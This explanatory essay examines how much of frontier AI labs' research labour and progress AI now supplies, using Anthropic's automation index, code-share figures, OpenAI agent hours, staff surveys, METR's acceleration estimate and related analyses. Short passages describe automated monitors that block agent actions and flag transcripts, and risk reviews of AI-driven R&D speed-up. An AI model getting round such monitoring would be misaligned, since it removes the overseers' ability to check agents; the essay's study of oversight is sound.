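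Parity compares progress without the AI to progress without the people, so AI has passed parity when it would make faster progress alone than people would. If people and AI are the only two contributors, that is also exactly when AI's Shapley share rises above half. Anyone who thinks of the crossover as a majority of the Shapley credit could therefore test for parity instead, without the averaging that the Shapley value requires.

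However, nobody is likely to run the test. Cotra points out that we will not easily know when AI first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. In April 2026, she thought that giant teams of agents would probably get stuck without people and that progress would stop within weeks, though she would not have been entirely shocked to learn that AI was already adequate. Her guess is hard to fit with the square-root formula, which implies that AI that did only a hundredth as much labour as the staff would still progress at a tenth of their pace if left alone. If she was right, people were indispensable for at least some of the work at that time.

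### Which rule fits Bostrom's purpose

Unless a counting rule is specified, the crossover is a range. In the laboratory where AI can replace people, the range runs from A = 1/3, above which removing the people would reduce progress by less than half, to A = 10, where AI accounts for half of spending. If AI's labour there doubled every six months, crossing the range would take about two and a half years. During that time, two people could disagree about whether the laboratory had passed the crossover and both be right under their own rules, so they could resolve the disagreement by stating those rules.

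Some rules still suit a given purpose better than others. Bostrom cares about the crossover because of the feedback, whose strength depends on the system's share of the total effort. Of the five rules, the share of research labour comes closest to measuring this when AI can replace people. Like optimization power, it measures effort, whereas the removal test and the progress multiplier measure results.

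The progress multiplier combines how much AI contributes with how much the extra effort achieves. Bostrom's equation has a separate term for each, so it does not favour the multiplier. Doubling the rate of improvement takes exactly twice the effort only if recalcitrance stays the same. In the square-root example, twice the effort raises the rate by only 41 percent, so recalcitrance has gone up.

The distinction matters, for example, when chips are scarce. Imagine a second laboratory with the same division of labour but so little experiment compute that progress grows only as labour^0.3. AI would have to do about nine times as much labour as the staff to double progress there, compared with three times as much in the first laboratory. When A = 3, AI does three quarters of the research labour in both laboratories, but only the first has reached the crossover by the multiplier.

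This rule can also go wrong unless labour is weighted by what it adds. In the laboratory with the bottleneck, AI does half the work, measured by the time people would have needed. Making the AI faster would not speed up the research, because it already does its half instantly and people cannot do theirs any sooner. There is no feedback unless AI learns to do some of the human half. A claim that AI does most of the research labour should therefore include an estimate of how much more research would get done if the AI were, say, 10 percent better.

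## Measuring how much of the research work AI does

To measure AI's share of research labour directly, a laboratory would have to list everything its people and agents did and estimate how long each item would have taken people. Companies have instead published figures that are easier to collect, such as how many tasks AI leads, how much code it writes, how long agents run and how much faster staff think they work. Most of the 2026 figures are well above one half if they are read as shares of labour. The main exception is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August.

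### Anthropic's automation index

The 26 percent comes from an index that Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things the company wants the public to be able to follow: how much AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it uses its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. It took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model chose the rating.

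The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The group listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
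| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the research work, up from under 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on over 90 percent of the work and did none autonomously.

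People and AI both contribute to nearly every task, so AI's share of the labour is neither 26 nor 90 percent. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on level 4 tasks, which it leads, 50 percent on level 3 tasks, where it collaborates, and 20 percent on the rest. If each task counts in proportion to the time people would need for it, with 26 percent of the work at level 4, 64 percent at level 3 and 10 percent below that, AI would do 55 percent of the labour. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent instead, which fit Epoch AI's descriptions about as well, AI would do 36 percent. The index is therefore consistent with AI doing either more or less than half of the labour.

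The jump since February may also exaggerate how much changed. If Claude was already collaborating on the tasks it now leads, then under the first set of assumptions its share of the labour rose by only about 8 percentage points when it took the lead. Improvement within a level would not show up.

Written records probably make AI's share of the research work look larger than it is. AI systems generate extensive logs of their work, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may leave only a short message.

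Claude may also be biased when it rates Claude. Anthropic had checked for this kind of bias in an earlier study of 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and a Claude judge that knew how the session ended compared the proposals with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the model's proposal 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time.

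A Claude judge therefore doesn't simply favour models like itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but picking the better of two next steps differs from deciding whether AI collaborated on a task or led it. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and drawing the line between levels 3 and 4 slightly differently could change the 26 percent figure substantially. A better check would be to have staff rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor measures like this one.

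### Lines of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Chan and colleagues cite an Alphabet figure that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google.

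These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, and writing code is only part of engineering. An engineer still has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck because agents produced code faster than people could review it. An engineer who spends the whole day instructing agents and reading the results is still doing part of the engineering, even though AI writes 100 percent of the code.

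Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If lines of code measured labour, this would be a labour uplift of 8, and AI would be doing 88 percent of the work. Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times an engineer's 2024 output, although engineers now type much less themselves. Anthropic explains that its records fail to attribute some of Claude's code to Claude, and that the other 20 percent includes files that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share of the lines is therefore probably higher than 80 percent.

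The value of the extra lines matters more than who wrote them. If the amount of code grows eightfold but each of the seven added units is worth 5 to 20 percent as much as the original, as in Kwa's example, the total value grows to only 1.35 to 2.4 times what it was.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion in a post. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". Taken at face value, a 90 percent share would make them ten times as productive.

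Code output is also growing rapidly outside AI laboratories. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded roughly a billion commits, or saved changes to code, in 2025. By the middle of 2026, it was on course for about 14 billion that year. Programmers were probably not doing fourteen times as much valuable work.

### Work that exists only because AI is cheap

Even good work can distort the count if nobody would have done it without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

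A hypothetical department of 48 engineers does four years' work every month. If Claude's only contribution there in April had been those fixes, AI would have done half of the department's labour that month. But the company had put off work of this kind for a long time and would never have assigned an engineer to it for four years. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objects more generally that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what work a company does.

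One could count only the work that people would have done without AI, but that would exclude the fixes, even though they were useful. A compromise is to count new work as the amount of staff time the company would have been willing to spend on it. If Anthropic would have assigned an engineer to the fixes for two months, they count as two months of labour rather than four years.

Counting the monitoring of AI agents as research labour would also raise AI's share of that labour without adding any research. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and people review about 50 of them, according to IT之家. AI does nearly all of this checking, which is needed only because the agents are in use.

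A fixed list of tasks also works poorly when the kinds of work change. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise results, which people need but AI systems may not if they can communicate in other ways. If AI made these memos unnecessary, a list that included them would show people still doing a task that no longer mattered. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and the list would then miss most of the work.

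### Agent hours at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition concerns what the system can do, so meeting it does not show how much of OpenAI's research the system does. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

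*OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news article by 龙, reports usage figures that OpenAI published alongside the announcement. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, so they accounted for 76 percent of the combined agent and human hours.

An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's, because agents often work much faster than people but can also spend hours on a mistaken approach. At 3.1 agent hours per human hour, AI does half the labour if an average agent hour replaces about 19 minutes of a researcher's work. That seems easy to achieve for routine coding, but less clear for an agent that is mostly waiting for an experiment to finish, or for the fourth of four agents that one researcher is running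 at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not as the number of researchers they could replace.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six categories of research activity, which run from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Output rose in all six between January and August. Research and infrastructure code rose most, by about 198,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher per day. Technical help and review rose by 159,000, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by 133,000. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or whether to stop a project, remained a very small part of the total.

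Part of the reason must be that decisions are short. "Stop this run" is only a few tokens but can save weeks of computing time, while a routine program may take thousands. AI could therefore still contribute a lot to planning, even with a small share of tokens. But the small share does show that the growth in agents' output came overwhelmingly from other work, so that growth is poor evidence that AI has taken over the choice of research directions.

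OpenAI also reported that people running experiments each ran more in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI did not credit the whole increase to agents, and warned that such figures are relatively easy to measure but may be hard to interpret.

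### What staff say about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids some of these problems, because they can take the value of the work into account. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI, which should exclude most of the work that people do only because AI makes it easy.

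If labour is measured by output, an uplift of 4 means AI does 75 percent of it. AI would still do half if the true uplift were 2. Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be "somewhat lower" than 4, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The best-known evidence for that tendency is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

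The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about researchers using 2026 models. The developers' overestimate of their speed with AI, by a factor of about 1.5, is more relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift in March was about 2.7 and AI did 63 percent of the labour. But their error need not be the same size, and a slightly larger one, a factor of 2, would reduce AI's share to half.

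When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks that they would not want to do by hand. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the later trial likely underestimated the speed-up. Such comparisons become harder to run as people depend more on AI, because fewer of them will agree to work without it.

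Surveys can also understate AI's capabilities. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

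Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took those changes into account, still objected that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A bigger sample would reduce random error but would not help if everyone overestimates. To correct the survey for overestimation, a company could time a random selection of tasks with and without AI.

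### Time, headcount and spending

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures for tracking the automation of AI research and argue that they work best together. A company could collect the information for several of them without asking anyone for an opinion.

One method uses time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their day between activities. The records show where people are still needed, which most other measures miss. In the earlier example where AI does half of every project instantly, the records would show people spending all their time on the other half, which is where to look for ways to speed up progress. However, they do not measure AI's share of the labour. If people stop writing code and spend all their time choosing experiments, the records will show that change but not how much code AI writes.

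Another measure is the number of researchers a company employs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a fall would point to more automation. A rise would not show that there was less automation, though, because a company may want to hire more researchers when they become more productive.

A company could also list the actions its AI may take without human approval. This list would show how much the company trusts its AI, but it can be misleading about how much of the work the AI does. An agent may need permission to start each experiment and still do everything else, or it may have broad permissions and seldom use them.

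Computing's share of research spending can rise for reasons other than automation, and it also varies between researchers. At OpenAI in August 2026, the median researcher used over $600 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000 worth. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, or $2,000 per working day, AI accounts for 23 percent of the combined cost of the median researcher and their agents, but 78 percent for a researcher at the $7,000 level. Customer prices include a profit margin, so the true cost to OpenAI may be lower.

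The way a company divides its chips between different kinds of research is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic warns against reading its own figures that way because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models. A safety team could therefore do a lot of work while using only a small share of the chips.

### Comparing the figures

The table converts each published figure into a share of labour, as if the figure measured labour directly. Where a company reported a multiple, the share is 1 − 1/multiple. For agent hours, the share is the hours worked by agents divided by all hours worked.

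| Figure | Date | AI's share if taken at face value | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads at Anthropic | August 2026 | 26% | Leaves out AI's part in all other tasks |
| Work where Claude collaborates or leads | August 2026 | Over 90% | Includes tasks where people do much of the work |
| Merged code that Claude wrote at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Leaves out directing and reviewing |
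| Eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 88% | Extra code may be worth little |
| Fourfold output, by staff estimates at Anthropic | March 2026 | 75% | People overestimate their speed |
| New code that AI generated at Google | Early 2026 | 50% | Covers coding only |
| 3.1 agent days per human day at OpenAI | August 2026 | 76% | An agent hour is not a researcher hour |

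These figures are strong evidence that AI does most of the coding at Anthropic. The evidence that it does most of the research labour there is weaker and comes largely from the staff poll, which would have to be wrong by a factor of two for AI's share to be only half. Given METR's trial, an error that large is possible. But the poll dates from March, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the work, up from almost none in February. If AI did not yet do half of the labour in March, it might well have done so by August.

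AI can do most of the labour of research and still be unable to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

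By contrast, AI agents outperformed human researchers in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The task was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

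In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and see at once which ones worked. Epoch AI's test required something closer to a new idea and compared the result with a single successful paper, which is a demanding standard because most human ideas also fail. Together, the results suggest that AI's share of the labour depends heavily on how much of the work people have already turned into a clear problem with a score. That preparation is also research labour, and none of the figures in the table measures it well.

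### Why the measurements are getting harder

Some tests are becoming too easy to measure how much models improve. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was only "at least" 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Models have also reached the practical maximum on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research. In 2024, they succeeded on it only about 20 percent of the time.

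Longer tasks are expensive to make because timing them means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. Evidence from inside the companies could replace some of these tests, but outsiders cannot see most of it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its October 2026 assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

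METR reports that, even with access to the redacted evidence, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. They also judged the models Anthropic had in July differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

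## Measuring whether progress has sped up and how much of it is due to AI

Investigators can also estimate AI's contribution from the models a laboratory produces instead of the work that goes into them. They measure how fast the models are improving, compare that with an earlier period, and divide the difference among its possible causes. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused most of the increase, then AI accounts for a large part of today's progress, regardless of how many lines of code it writes.

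This method doesn't require deciding what an hour of an agent's time is worth. But progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, so a faster pace does not by itself show that AI is contributing more.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR used this method in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half METR employees. The team conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes forecasts for a future model and measures of reinforcement learning, in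 which a model learns from graded attempts at problems.

METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because it neither requested nor received access to test them itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. However, Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find much acceleration, which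 makes it less likely that their expectations led them to find it.

### Measuring the pace

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models score close to zero on it at first and close to the maximum later. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best fit the results. Two models can then be compared even if they have few tests in common, as long as results from other models link the tests each one took. METR used Anthropic's version of this index, called AECI.

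METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, gives the later trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

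The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how far apart the tasks are in difficulty, because progress can seem to speed up when models reach tasks that are closer together. Benchmark results show which tasks are harder, but show less clearly how much harder they are. When METR tried other assumptions about the spread of difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

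The best models also solve more and more of the problems in Anthropic's benchmarks, which could hide some of their latest gains and leaves fewer tests to base the estimate on. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models from later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

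### A lasting change or a single jump

A single large jump can raise the average pace of progress over a year without changing the pace for good. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above earlier Claude models, may have been such a jump. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable reading of the public models, but not of the full set. The unreleased models continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

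dprkay finds that the data also fit a middle possibility quite well, in which Anthropic's models jumped at Mythos and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but some of the gain behind the 1.9 would be a one-off and so little evidence of the current pace.

The measured acceleration also depends on which companies are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the later speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case other companies' scores are a poorer guide to ability and the figure for Anthropic alone deserves more weight. The gap might also be real, since companies may speed up by different amounts.

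Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, but the field as a whole did not. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI could complete was already doubling about twice as often as it had before 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so comparing with earlier years would probably show a larger acceleration than 1.9.

AI doing research was probably not the main cause of that earlier speed-up. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can therefore double the pace without AI taking over any of the research. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending. Progress at Anthropic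 had sped up further by October 2026.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. It applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to more open-ended work.

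### Dividing the speed-up among its causes

A laboratory normally has more chips and researchers each year, but this growth does not explain an acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs growing inputs just to keep a steady pace. By this reasoning, additional chips or researchers can explain the faster pace only if their numbers grew faster than in the baseline period. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

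METR, which had Anthropic's internal data on the size of its training runs, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the simplest explanation other than AI, which is that Anthropic's models improved faster because it scaled them up faster.

Other causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier rather than from more research effort, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. In Bostrom's equation, this would be a fall in recalcitrance, so it should not count as effort from AI or from people.

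A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, although trying more ideas helps less if people were already trying the best ones.

METR guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. That timing makes sense because a new model needs time to improve its successor, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a model's help with research has an effect.

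According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely alone could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the parts of training that matter most, although researchers saw early "signs of life". Anthropic therefore resembled the laboratory with the bottleneck, where AI doubled progress but could not finish a project without people. If METR is right about both the speed-up and the limits, Anthropic would slow down a good deal without AI, but probably far more without its researchers.

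### Who gets credit for extra experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably did grow faster. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles experiment compute, progress doubles, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Without the extra compute, progress would have risen by only 46 percent. Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, with 55 percent going to AI and 45 percent to compute.

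Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarizes the argument, reports that applying this split to METR's estimate attributes 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI, 36 percent to experiment compute and 20 percent to other causes. The interviews lend the argument some support. One researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

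Tadepalli calculated what a well-run company would do, but Anthropic may have acted differently. Chips might have been too scarce or too expensive for experiment compute to keep up with labour. Tadepalli accepts that this would raise AI's share, but calculates that the share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic could also have been slow to move chips from other uses to research. For this to raise AI's share to 80 percent, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe of a company that watches its compute so closely.

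The two percentages may also measure different things. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, it would have added fewer chips without AI. METR's 80 percent could then be a fair estimate of how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI, including the part that came from extra experiments AI made worthwhile. Tadepalli's 44 percent is closer to what AI itself supplied, so it is the better figure for counting effort without crediting AI for the chips, provided that experiment compute did keep pace with labour.

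Anthropic could settle part of this disagreement by publishing figures back to 2024 on how it allocates its compute, which is one of the three measurements it proposed in September. Outsiders could then see whether experiment compute grew faster after October 2025 than before.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic removed included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered.

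The estimate of 1.9 is much easier to check than the 80 percent figure, because METR's graph shows the scores and people such as dprkay can draw their own trend lines through them. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers cannot tell how METR weighed hiring or experiment compute, or whether all the redacted evidence supported the same conclusion. The published report also does not break down the acceleration, or AI's part in it, by stage of training.

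According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since a detailed account of why its research sped up could show them how to do the same. But METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

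Redactions had already affected what the public knew about the pace. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". A factor of 2 is close to a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

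### Turning the speed-up into a share

To compare METR's result with the crossover, we have to convert it into a share of current progress. Call the old pace 1. Anthropic now improves its models at a pace of 1.9, so the increase is 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, it supplies 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38 percent. In general,

AI's share = a × (m − 1) ÷ m

where m is the current pace as a multiple of the old one and a is the fraction of the increase due to AI.

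This is another form of the progress-multiplier rule. Without AI's added help, the pace would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The multiplier is below 1.9 because AI accounts for only part of the acceleration. AI's share of research labour would be larger than 38 percent because, as Cotra argues, doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour.

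The table shows the share for several speeds and three assumptions about how much of the increase is due to AI: 44 percent (Tadepalli), 80 percent (METR), and 100 percent as an upper limit.

| Current pace compared with the baseline | AI's share if 44% of the increase is due to AI | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.4 times | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 times | 21% | 38% | 47% |
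| 3 times | 29% | 53% | 67% |

With METR's figure of 80 percent for AI's share of the increase in pace, AI supplies half of current progress when the pace is about 2.7 times the old one. That pace is within the confidence interval for the benchmark scores, but near its upper end. With Tadepalli's 44 percent, AI never supplies half, however fast progress becomes, because its share of total progress cannot exceed its share of the increase. AI's share of the increase therefore matters at least as much as the pace itself, even though the evidence for that share is much weaker.

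The calculation combines two figures that refer to slightly different times. The 1.9 is an average for the period since October 2025, while the 80 percent describes the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace was still rising, AI's share was higher than 38 percent by then.

It also wrongly assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. Anthropic reports that its engineers' code output was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Much of that year falls within METR's baseline. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey estimated that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They included METR's own staff, so the figure is only a rough guide to Anthropic.

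If AI also made progress 1.3 times as fast in the baseline period, it supplied 23 percent of the old pace. Adding that 0.23 to the 0.72 raises AI's share of the current pace from 38 to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure is probably too high, because progress usually increases by a smaller proportion than labour does. Under the square-root rule from the earlier examples, AI would have supplied 12 percent of the old pace and would supply 44 percent of the current one.

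AI's share also depends on whether larger training runs are counted. They improve models even without new ideas, and the calculation above includes them in everyone else's contribution. Cotra estimates that research advances would have to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which implies that growth in training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace. If compute growth still supplies the same amount, research now accounts for between 1.4 and 1.57 of the 1.9, and AI's 0.72 is 46 to 51 percent of research progress. Including AI's earlier help, with the square-root rule applied only to research, raises this to 51 to 56 percent.

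## Working back from faster progress to research labour

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and AI probably accounts for between a third and a half of the current pace. AI's share of the research labour should be larger, because progress rises by a smaller proportion than labour does. In November 2026 Cotra worked backwards from the doubling and estimated that AI has raised Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. Her method avoids valuing agent hours or lines of code, but it depends on assumptions about how labour turns into progress.

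### From overall progress to research advances

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the compute multipliers that researchers have found. The product of the two is called effective compute. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and finds a multiplier of two, its effective compute rises fourfold.

Suppose effective compute normally doubles three times a year, once because of larger training runs and twice because of research. For progress to go twice as fast, it has to double six times a year. AI's help with research does not make the training runs grow any faster, so they still supply one doubling and research must supply five instead of two. Research advances therefore have to come 2.5 times as fast. In general, if research supplies a fraction f of normal growth, doubling the total requires research advances to come

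1 + 1/f

times as fast. The answer is 2.5 if f is two thirds, which is Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and 3 if f is one half.

Published growth rates point to slightly higher numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The estimates it cites of the yearly gain from research range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all stages of training. The lowest estimate for frontier models is 2.5-fold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and research on frontier models yields a 2.5-fold to tenfold gain, f is between 38 and 60 percent, and research advances have to come 2.7 to 3.6 times as fast.

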